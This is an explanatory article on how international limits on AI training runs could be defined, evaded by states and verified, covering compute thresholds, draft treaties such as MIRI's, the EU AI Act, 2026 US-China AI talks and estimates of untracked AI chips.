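# Secret AI training runs and the detection of violations of international limits

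## What a training limit would restrict and how it could be broken

An international training limit is an agreement among states not to train artificial intelligence (AI) models above a certain size or level of ability. No such limit was publicly reported to be in force in early December 2026, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one might contain and how a state might cheat on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research institute RAND, argues that even rivals might cooperate because advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain or could escape human control. But it adds that a state that holds back alone may fall behind, so governments may refuse any limit if they cannot check whether others are cheating.

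How hard it would be to check compliance with a training limit depends on what the limit counts, how much hardware a forbidden run would use, and how long it would use it.

### What a large training run needs

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training run is the computation that produces or improves them. Usually, the chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and make those changes. They repeat this process, often hundreds of thousands of times.

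Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, so engineers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total over a run measures the run's size. For the most common type of language model there is a handy approximation:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6×10^24 FLOP.

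Ordinary computers are far too slow for a job like that, so developers use specialised AI chips. Analysts usually compare these chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", based on the H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. During training, the 100-billion-parameter model's parameters and the values used to update them take up roughly 1.6 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 20 chips just to hold the model, and thousands to train it in a reasonable time. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast networking.

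A large training run also needs a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so 10,000 of them need roughly 14 megawatts and 100,000 need about 140. Almost all of that power ends up as heat, so the site also needs a large cooling plant. The run needs researchers to choose the data and the design, engineers to restart it when chips fail (with tens of thousands of chips, some always will), and technicians to look after the building. An outsider might notice the power use, the cooling plant or the staff, so large runs are harder to hide than small ones.

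Training has two phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Post-training is any further training of an existing model. Developers may show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

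Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, and each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training takes. The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Reinforcement learning also makes the two harder to separate, because the model's attempts are a form of inference and can take up much of the computing time. A limit on "training" has to specify whether those operations count, and whether post-training counts towards the total of the original run. A state that finished pre-training just below a limit and continued with post-training could argue, with some justification, that it had done two permitted runs.

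### Limits on compute and limits on capability

A compute threshold caps either the total computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP, or the computing speed of a site, measured in FLOP per second. Even a slow site can reach any total if it runs for long enough. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider both kinds of threshold in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They also mention rules that would restrict the networking inside a data centre, require a licence for each run, or control the training data and algorithms.

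A capability threshold limits what a model can do, as measured by tests. Baker and colleagues contrast a rule that a model must have used fewer than X operations with a rule that it must score below Y on a specific risk evaluation. One of their examples would require developers to test how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests indicated unmanageable risk, the developers would have to address it before deploying the model on a large scale.

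Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute serves as a stand-in mainly because it can be measured earlier. A monitor can count the chips at a site before a run starts, calculate how much computation they could do in a month, and keep a running total while they work. Abilities can be tested only once there is a model. Developers can and do test half-trained versions, but this requires access to the model, and later post-training can add abilities that the early versions lacked. By the time a finished model fails the test, the model that the agreement was meant to prevent already exists. It is also a file that can fit on a portable drive. The 100-billion-parameter model, for example, takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

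Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it errs in both directions. A huge run on weather data might cross a compute threshold without producing anything dangerous. Developers with better methods can get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold permits stronger models over time. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, and a limit at that level would allow stronger models now than it would have then. They concede that no single measure is perfect but defend FLOP thresholds as relatively straightforward. Baker and colleagues are more guarded, noting that even perfect proof that a run stayed below X operations would not show that X was the right limit, which takes a separate analysis.

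A capability threshold would still require monitoring of computing, because inspectors cannot test a model that nobody has disclosed. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule, because the inspecting side has to identify which models, data and code the other side used, and can then run whatever tests the rule requires.

### How long a forbidden run would take

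An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at peak. It rarely gets there, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A common working assumption is 40% of the peak, or 4×10^14 FLOP a second. For 10,000 chips the sum is:

10,000 × 4×10^14 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10^23 FLOP per day

At that rate, training the example model (6×10^24 FLOP) takes about 17 days. The table applies the same calculation to a range of possible limits.

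| Total FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

These entries are calculated, not taken from real runs, and they depend on the assumptions. If the chips ran at 30% of peak instead of 40%, every entry would grow by a third. The figure of 10^15 operations a second is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. An agreement that didn't specify the number format would leave room for disputes over what counts as one operation.

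Even so, the table shows that the time needed to break a limit depends heavily on where it is set. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. To break a limit of 10^27 FLOP, it would have to keep the same chips hidden and running for about eight years, by which time the model would very likely be obsolete. A higher limit is therefore easier to police, but it also allows much larger training runs.

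The speed of a run also determines how quickly a monitor has to react. Wasil and colleagues want reliable warning signs that appear before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. If a site with 100,000 chips can pass 10^25 FLOP in three days, a monthly inspection could at best show that a violation had already happened. Baker and colleagues study only what they call large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over multiple months. Three thousand H100s running for three months do just under 10^25 FLOP, so even if all of that paper's methods worked, they would be of little use for detecting violations of a limit much below that level.

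### Three ways to break a limit

The most obvious way to cheat is to train at an undeclared site, meaning a data centre that the state has not reported and opened to agreed monitoring. The violator needs AI chips that no monitor knows about, along with the power, cooling and staff to run them. The chips need not all be in one building, and Baker and colleagues put large, decentralised collections of chips in the same category as hidden data centres. If the agreement obliges states to declare every large site, an undeclared one is itself a violation, whatever its chips are computing. The legal question is then fairly simple, but the facts may be harder to establish because the accused state can reply that the building houses something else.

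A state can also leave some of the work at a declared site out of its reports, even though the monitor knows about the building and the chips. At a site with 100,000 H100s, one tenth of the computing equals the output of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Leaving out that tenth would make a site running at 40% of peak appear to run at 36%. A monitor who cannot tell those two figures apart cannot rule out a run of that size, and an honest operator with faulty equipment could show the same gap. Missing computing time will remain ambiguous evidence until someone finds a way to estimate the best achievable utilisation for a given workload, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research challenge.

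The remaining way to break the limit is to declare a run but describe it falsely, so that the monitor knows the chips are in use but is misled about what they are doing. The operator might understate the number of operations, present training as inference, or report one long run as several short ones. Some of these cases are plain lies, but others depend on how the agreement defines its terms. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer trains one model in three stages of 4×10^25 FLOP each. The total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP breaks the limit only if the agreement adds the stages together, so both governments could agree on the facts but disagree about whether the developer had violated it.

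A state could combine these methods, for instance by pre-training a model openly up to the limit and then continuing its training in secret somewhere else.

Researchers divide up the problem along similar lines. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, the task is to confirm that models were produced as claimed and have the claimed properties. For undeclared computing, the task is to account for all use of the known sites and to establish that there are no hidden ones. This division is useful because success at one task is little evidence of success at the others. For example, even perfect meters in every declared data centre would not detect an undeclared one.

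A state that has broken the limit might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define such a refusal as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume that it conceals a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would prevent states from escaping blame by refusing inspection, but a state could also be accused of secret training when nobody has seen any sign of a run. It may have refused for other reasons, such as protecting military or commercial secrets.

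### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not announced anything resembling a training limit. In July 2026 Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the coming talks to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Any training limit would need such a definition.

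The talks opened in September alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive. On 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and promised another exchange by November. It did not define what would count as an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global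 governance".

An incident channel would do little to expose secret training, because a secret run that goes smoothly produces no incident to report. The experts VOA interviewed before the November talks had accidents and attacks in mind, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers or an AI-driven cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

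The plans for November were slightly more relevant. In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A capability threshold would require shared testing methods, but sharing them is a much smaller commitment than promising not to build a model that fails the tests.

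Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the scope and operation of the incident mechanism were still unclear. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no timetable and did not explain what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply.

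Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA did not find this in the written statements from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns how AI is used and does not restrict training.

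UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the 27th as the date of the round of talks due in November. It described the September talks, which Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired, as the first round. That count is uncertain, because when a journalist asked on 8 October when the new mechanism would first meet, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. UDN was reporting a plan, so its report is not evidence that the November round took place or produced anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

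## What draft agreements prohibit, permit and exempt

Governments have announced talks, but the written proposals for a training limit come from researchers and campaigners. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and found that only four specify a numerical limit. The others, including papers by Baker and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues, focus on how to check compliance and leave the limit open.

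The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The paper sets out the treaty article by article, with a commentary. Scher and colleagues call the treaty's numbers guesses and accept that the political will to adopt it does not exist. The draft is still worth reading as if it were law, because two governments arguing over a suspected violation would probably start with the definitions.

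### The proposed limits

The other three proposals with figures are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table follows the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Supervision or licence from | Rules on computing speed |
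|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence from 10^18 |

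The highest limits are a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would prohibit training another model on that scale, while a limit of 10^27 would allow runs more than 300 times as large.

Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they wanted a buffer against improving methods. On the estimate they use, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model roughly as capable as one that takes 9×10^24 FLOP to train today.

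Their separate limit on post-training applies to models that already exist. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these, so no treaty could stop people from using them, but a post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP would at least prevent large modifications. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities. Somebody would then have to judge whether the capabilities had increased, and the other side could contest the judgement. A limit on pre-training alone would not cover post-training or the use of existing models, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that much of the danger will probably come from these.

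The last column of the table includes different kinds of rules. Aguirre applies his ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second to running a finished model. His example of initial rules would also have companies register runs above 10^25 FLOP in an American database, which is milder than requiring a licence. MIRI uses its figure of 16 H100-equivalents to define which groups of chips a state must declare. Scher and colleagues chose it because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, and because very few private individuals own that many chips.

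*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally set a training compute threshold and regulate AI above it. The campaign group PauseAI also considers a model's number of parameters.

### When several runs count as one

Suppose a developer in a country bound by the MIRI draft trains a model in three separate runs of 6×10^23 FLOP, each continuing from the last. With 10,000 H100s, each run takes less than two days. The finished model has received 1.8×10^24 FLOP of training, nearly twice the limit, although each run stayed below it.

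The developer has a decent argument that it complied with the MIRI draft. Article IV bans "any training run" above 10^24 FLOP, and the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Nothing in the definitions counts a run as part of the one it continues, so on a literal reading the developer carried out three lawful runs.

A rival government could reply that this was one run with two pauses, just as a long run restarted after a chip failure is still considered the same run. It could also cite Article VIII, but that article restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, and splitting a run requires no new method.

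One could also argue that the developer broke the treaty twice. The draft defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training, and caps it at 10^23 FLOP. If the first run was the pre-training, each of the two continuations was six times over the cap. The developer could respond by citing the commentary, where Scher and colleagues explain that they meant this cap for models older than the treaty. The same facts therefore support a finding of no violation, one violation or two.

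In practice the developer would have trouble getting that far openly with runs above 10^22 FLOP, because each one needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would presumably recognise the model from earlier runs. The gap matters more below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires neither a report nor approval. A developer could take a model past 10^24 FLOP without filing a report by doing just over a hundred consecutive runs of slightly less than 10^22 FLOP each. The treaty's monitors might still notice the runs if they took place in a declared data centre, but it is unclear which rule the runs would break.

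Aguirre avoids most of this by attaching the total to the model instead of the run. Under his rule, a fine-tuned model's training compute includes all the compute used for the original model, for fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data. In the example, the total is 1.8×10^24 FLOP however many times the developer stopped. But Aguirre does not count trial models that developers discard after seeing the results. A developer that trained five candidates with 6×10^23 FLOP each and kept the best would therefore report only 6×10^23 of the 3×10^24 FLOP it used. Counting discarded trials would penalize ordinary experimentation. If they are not counted, though, a monitor would need assurance that the developer had deleted the four rejected models and had not used their outputs to train the fifth.

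A state could also do part of a forbidden run at declared sites and the rest at hidden ones, keeping each part below the limit while the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin that sets a lower threshold for each category of site, for instance half the real limit. If the total exceeds the limit, at least one part must exceed half of it.

A margin like that would catch only some sets of successive runs that together exceed the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, monitors would step in at 5×10^23, and each of the three runs in the example would trigger an inquiry. The developer could instead do four runs of 4.5×10^23, which add up to the same 1.8×10^24 without triggering an inquiry. Catching a run split into n parts requires a threshold of one nth of the limit, and a developer can choose n. A safety margin is therefore a poor substitute for a rule that counts successive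 runs together, and widening it means monitors have to investigate more innocent projects.

The MIRI draft defines an operation more carefully. Monitors would count the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers. The draft's definition of a training run mentions reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the model's attempts count toward the total.

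### The monitored band and restricted research

The MIRI draft allows training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Before starting, the developer has to estimate the total FLOP and give the treaty's technical body access to all the code and data. The code may use only techniques from an approved list, which the technical body maintains.

MIRI's researchers expect the list of permitted methods to include all the major known ones from the start, so it would mainly keep out new ones. An unlisted method in a developer's code would be evidence of forbidden research, but not conclusive evidence, since engineers constantly adjust their methods and may not regard a small change as a new technique. The technical body would approve some small modifications in advance, so the dispute would then be over which changes count as small.

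The technical body could also exempt whole activities. Scher and colleagues mention safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's director-general considers safe. Exempted runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, but the United States and China could each veto an exemption.

Restrictions on research apply at any scale. Scher and colleagues include them because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only chips were limited. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to monitor. That includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would divide this research into controlled work, which states must monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may carry out,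 fund, teach or publish. Research on a specific application such as drug discovery stays legal as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities.

Some research can fall on both sides of this line. Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train its scan-reading model with half the usual data. The draft encourages medical research, but if the method also works on language models, it is the kind of improvement the draft restricts. The team may not find out until someone tries it. MIRI's researchers have since admitted that they do not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research or a settled general approach to checking compliance.

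Controls on chips would catch only some of this research. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, studied how much computing went into developing the algorithmic innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. MIRI's researchers cite his finding that about two thirds of the innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, and that about two thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP in their experiments. The MIRI draft starts monitoring at those thresholds, so groups that it would not monitor could have developed most of these innovations. MIRI's researchers conclude that chip controls, even if states applied them thoroughly, would block only about a third of such innovation.

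That fraction is rough because it comes from methods that ended up in two particular models. It also leaves out a later stage of research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test the promising ones at scale. A test above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips would expose the new method to inspectors, though a state with hidden chips could run the test on those instead.

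*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how to check compliance. It cites Barnett's finding that around half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so most of the paper's 28 measures are aimed at people and organisations. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and search warrants issued by an international judge. Another twelve would apply to organisations that have declared themselves capable of restricted research, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

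One of those twelve is an AI program that reads an organisation's code and research documents and reports only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure the program saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also suggests full-time auditors, like the inspectors stationed at American nuclear power plants, and regular statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions. Five more measures would check how declared chips are used. The final three are meant to stop the development or spread of advanced algorithms and of AI systems that can do research.

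Some of these measures are not ready for use, and Scher concedes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. In one of the five, national leaders publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence. He expects legal prohibition alone to cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls that estimate speculative.

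Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. This limits what his measures could establish, because an auditor with full access to a laboratory would still have to decide whether the work there is illegal. He also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Those systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

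### Safety research, military sites and synthetic data

An exemption for safety research would resemble the biological weapons treaty's exemption for protective work, but it could be hard to apply because research on making AI safe often makes it more capable as well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, began largely as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. Testing a model's most dangerous abilities can also involve training it to display them. A government and its rival could honestly disagree about whether either activity was safety work or forbidden development.

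The monitors might want an exemption, because after years without frontier research they might no longer know what a secret project could achieve. MIRI's researchers have discussed letting the international authorities run a closely supervised project, using only as many chips as the authorities think a violator could have. The researchers have not endorsed the idea, which would involve some of the research the treaty exists to prevent.

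For military sites, the MIRI draft keeps the limits on training but relaxes the inspections. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues reason that armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse ordinary monitoring even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. They still want assurance that nobody is training forbidden models there, and they acknowledge that unequal treatment could look unfair. Relaxed inspections also give a government that intends to cheat an obvious place to do so. A separate kind of rule would limit what military models can do. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting training data, such as data about weapons, but note that small models may be good enough for many narrow military tasks.

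Synthetic data is training material generated by another AI model, and using it can keep some of the computation behind a new model from counting toward the limit. For example, a developer could use gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with about 5×10^24 FLOP, to generate a large collection of text, then train a new model on it with 9×10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft's definitions, only the second step is a training run, and it stays below the limit. Inspectors could still object, because the draft treats data generation as a method that must be on the approved list.

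Aguirre's counting rule instead adds the computing used to train a larger model to the total for any new model trained on its outputs, a practice called distillation. The new model in the example would then count as at least 5.9×10^24 FLOP, almost six times MIRI's limit. The rule makes it harder to pass on abilities without counting the computing behind them, but it requires knowing where the training data came from. A lot of text on the web is now AI-generated, and a developer may not know which models produced it or how much computing was used to train them.

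### The European Union's threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and now in force, has a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit, but developers may still train and sell models that exceed it. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) classes this use of a threshold as an initial filter, which picks out models for closer attention.

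The Act is clearer than the MIRI draft about how to add up computation across training runs. Article 51 refers to the cumulative amount of computation, which under recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before deployment. Three successive runs of 6×10^24 FLOP would therefore count as 1.8×10^25 and cross the threshold. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves, so a developer might still contest some of the details.

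Article 2 has broad exclusions. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and research and development on any model before it goes on the market. These exclusions make sense in a product safety law. In an international training limit, they would remove most of what the limit was meant to cover, because a state that trained a model in secret would not be selling it and would very likely have a military reason for building it.

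### Checkable claims and disputes about them

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers and published on 24 November, examines how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". A promise to avoid dangerous AI, for example, is too vague to check, but an inspector with the right records could confirm or refute a claim that a model's training, including every earlier run it builds on, used less than 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues do something similar with a promise to stop developing a risky model. Continued development would produce a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history, which inspectors could look for.

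Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary ways to check such claims. The MIRI draft seems to include measures of each kind: on-site inspections, reruns of declared computations to see whether they give the declared results, and monitoring devices built into chips. Shih and colleagues caution that the available methods vary in maturity, and they want more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

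Even when a claim is precise, governments may disagree about the evidence. Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a short-notice inspection. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and it approves inspections by consensus, so an inspection of either country would need that country's consent.

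Scher and colleagues try to compensate by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and having each run its own verification effort. This should make it harder for either country to hide a violation from the other. But the two governments need not agree on what they have seen, and either could block the council from officially finding that it had broken the treaty.

Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to ambiguous evidence. A government that suspects a violation could ask for clarification, then focus its checks on the suspected site or organisation, and then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case it could demand a temporary shutdown of declared AI clusters, but this would be expensive and would not affect hidden ones. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, so that a state could not carry out a serious violation through a series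 of small, ambiguous ones.

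## Estimates of how many chips a state could hide

A secret training run needs unmonitored AI chips. Nobody can count these directly, but researchers can set a rough upper limit on their number by estimating how many AI chips have been made worldwide and subtracting those with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten did this using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

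### Counting the world's chips

The estimate starts from the 20.2 million chips produced by the end of 2025. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, which left 4.5 million. It assigned 1.12 million of the remainder to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unexplained.

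These estimates refer to "chips", but Epoch AI's figures are in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with American export rules, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts them to only about 224,000. A missing million H100-equivalents could be some 430,000 TPUv7s or nearly seven million H20s, and the H20s would be far harder to conceal.

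Many of the 3.36 million probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories. The largest of the specialised cloud companies, CoreWeave, probably owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 615,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). CoreWeave alone may therefore account for almost a fifth of the 3.36 million. The unexplained million is still not far short of the roughly 1.2 million that Anthropic used for all its research, training and services at that time.

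The world's stock has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that manufacturers had sold roughly 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. A Russian news report on Epoch AI's estimates, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says the total grew 2.6 times over the following year, which would bring it to about 31 million by mid-2026. If the unexplained share has stayed at about 5%, the unexplained amount has grown from one million to about 1.5 million.

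A newer Epoch AI estimate uses customs records and production data to trace where the hardware went. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the estimate found that about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and less than 10% to China, although China received 18% of the chips. The ownership data gave China a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, partly because they excluded smuggled chips.

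The method is unreliable because the remainder is about as large as the errors in the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). In March, it had cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to figures that Amazon had disclosed. Neither correction had anything to do with concealment, so a government that accused a rival of hiding a million chips on this kind of evidence might be relying on an error in the estimate.

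Chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. The rest were presumably in transit, in warehouses or awaiting installation. A chip that a monitor cannot find in any data centre may therefore not have been installed yet.

### Owners and locations

A monitor may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI also keeps a list of large data centres, and when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the list covered sites housing about 15% of the 20.2 million. A later analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, put the share at 26% as of March 2026. The list concentrates on the biggest sites, so a more thorough search would find more, but open sources do not currently show where most of the world's AI computing power is.

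The unexplained million may not be an upper limit, because it covers only chips without a known owner, and a government could also hide chips that belong to a known company. Epoch AI estimates that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. If they left 1% of it out of their declarations, Chinese monitors would miss about 140,000 H100-equivalents. American monitors would have a similar problem with the 1.12 million attributed to China, because its buyers are identified only as Chinese.

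Chip accounting therefore limits how many chips a state could hide only if known owners have to show inspectors their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that they would, and that states would declare most of their capacity when they join, leaving only the rest to be found. Seven of the eight proposals they compared include a registry of chip locations.

### What a hidden stock could do

A MIRI researcher has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even if governments carried out MIRI's draft treaty, but warned that nobody knows. Some would be chips that a state had put aside before the treaty began, and some might be gaming chips adapted for AI.

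Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, the low end of the range would cost roughly $300 million and the high end more than $15 billion. A state could hide the smaller sum in its defence budget, but the larger one would be much harder to hide. A state that already owned the chips, however, would not have to buy them.

The table shows how quickly different hidden stocks of chips could exceed three possible limits if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The 660,000 figure is an estimate of the chips smuggled into China, explained below.

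| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low end of the MIRI guess) | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 (high end of the MIRI guess) | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 660,000 (smuggled into China) | 63 minutes | 11 hours | 44 days |
| 1 million (unexplained remainder) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These are best cases for the violator. They assume that one organisation controls the whole stock and can run it as a single machine. Smuggled chips, and presumably most of the chips in the unexplained million, belong to many different buyers. The calculation also leaves out the failed experiments that usually come before a successful run.

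Even with those allowances, the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP looks easy to break, since a tenth of the chips at the low end of the guess would be enough to exceed it in a month. A violator would need close to the high end of the guess to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a few months.

### Tracking new chips

Newly made chips are much easier to follow than those already sold, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML makes all extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

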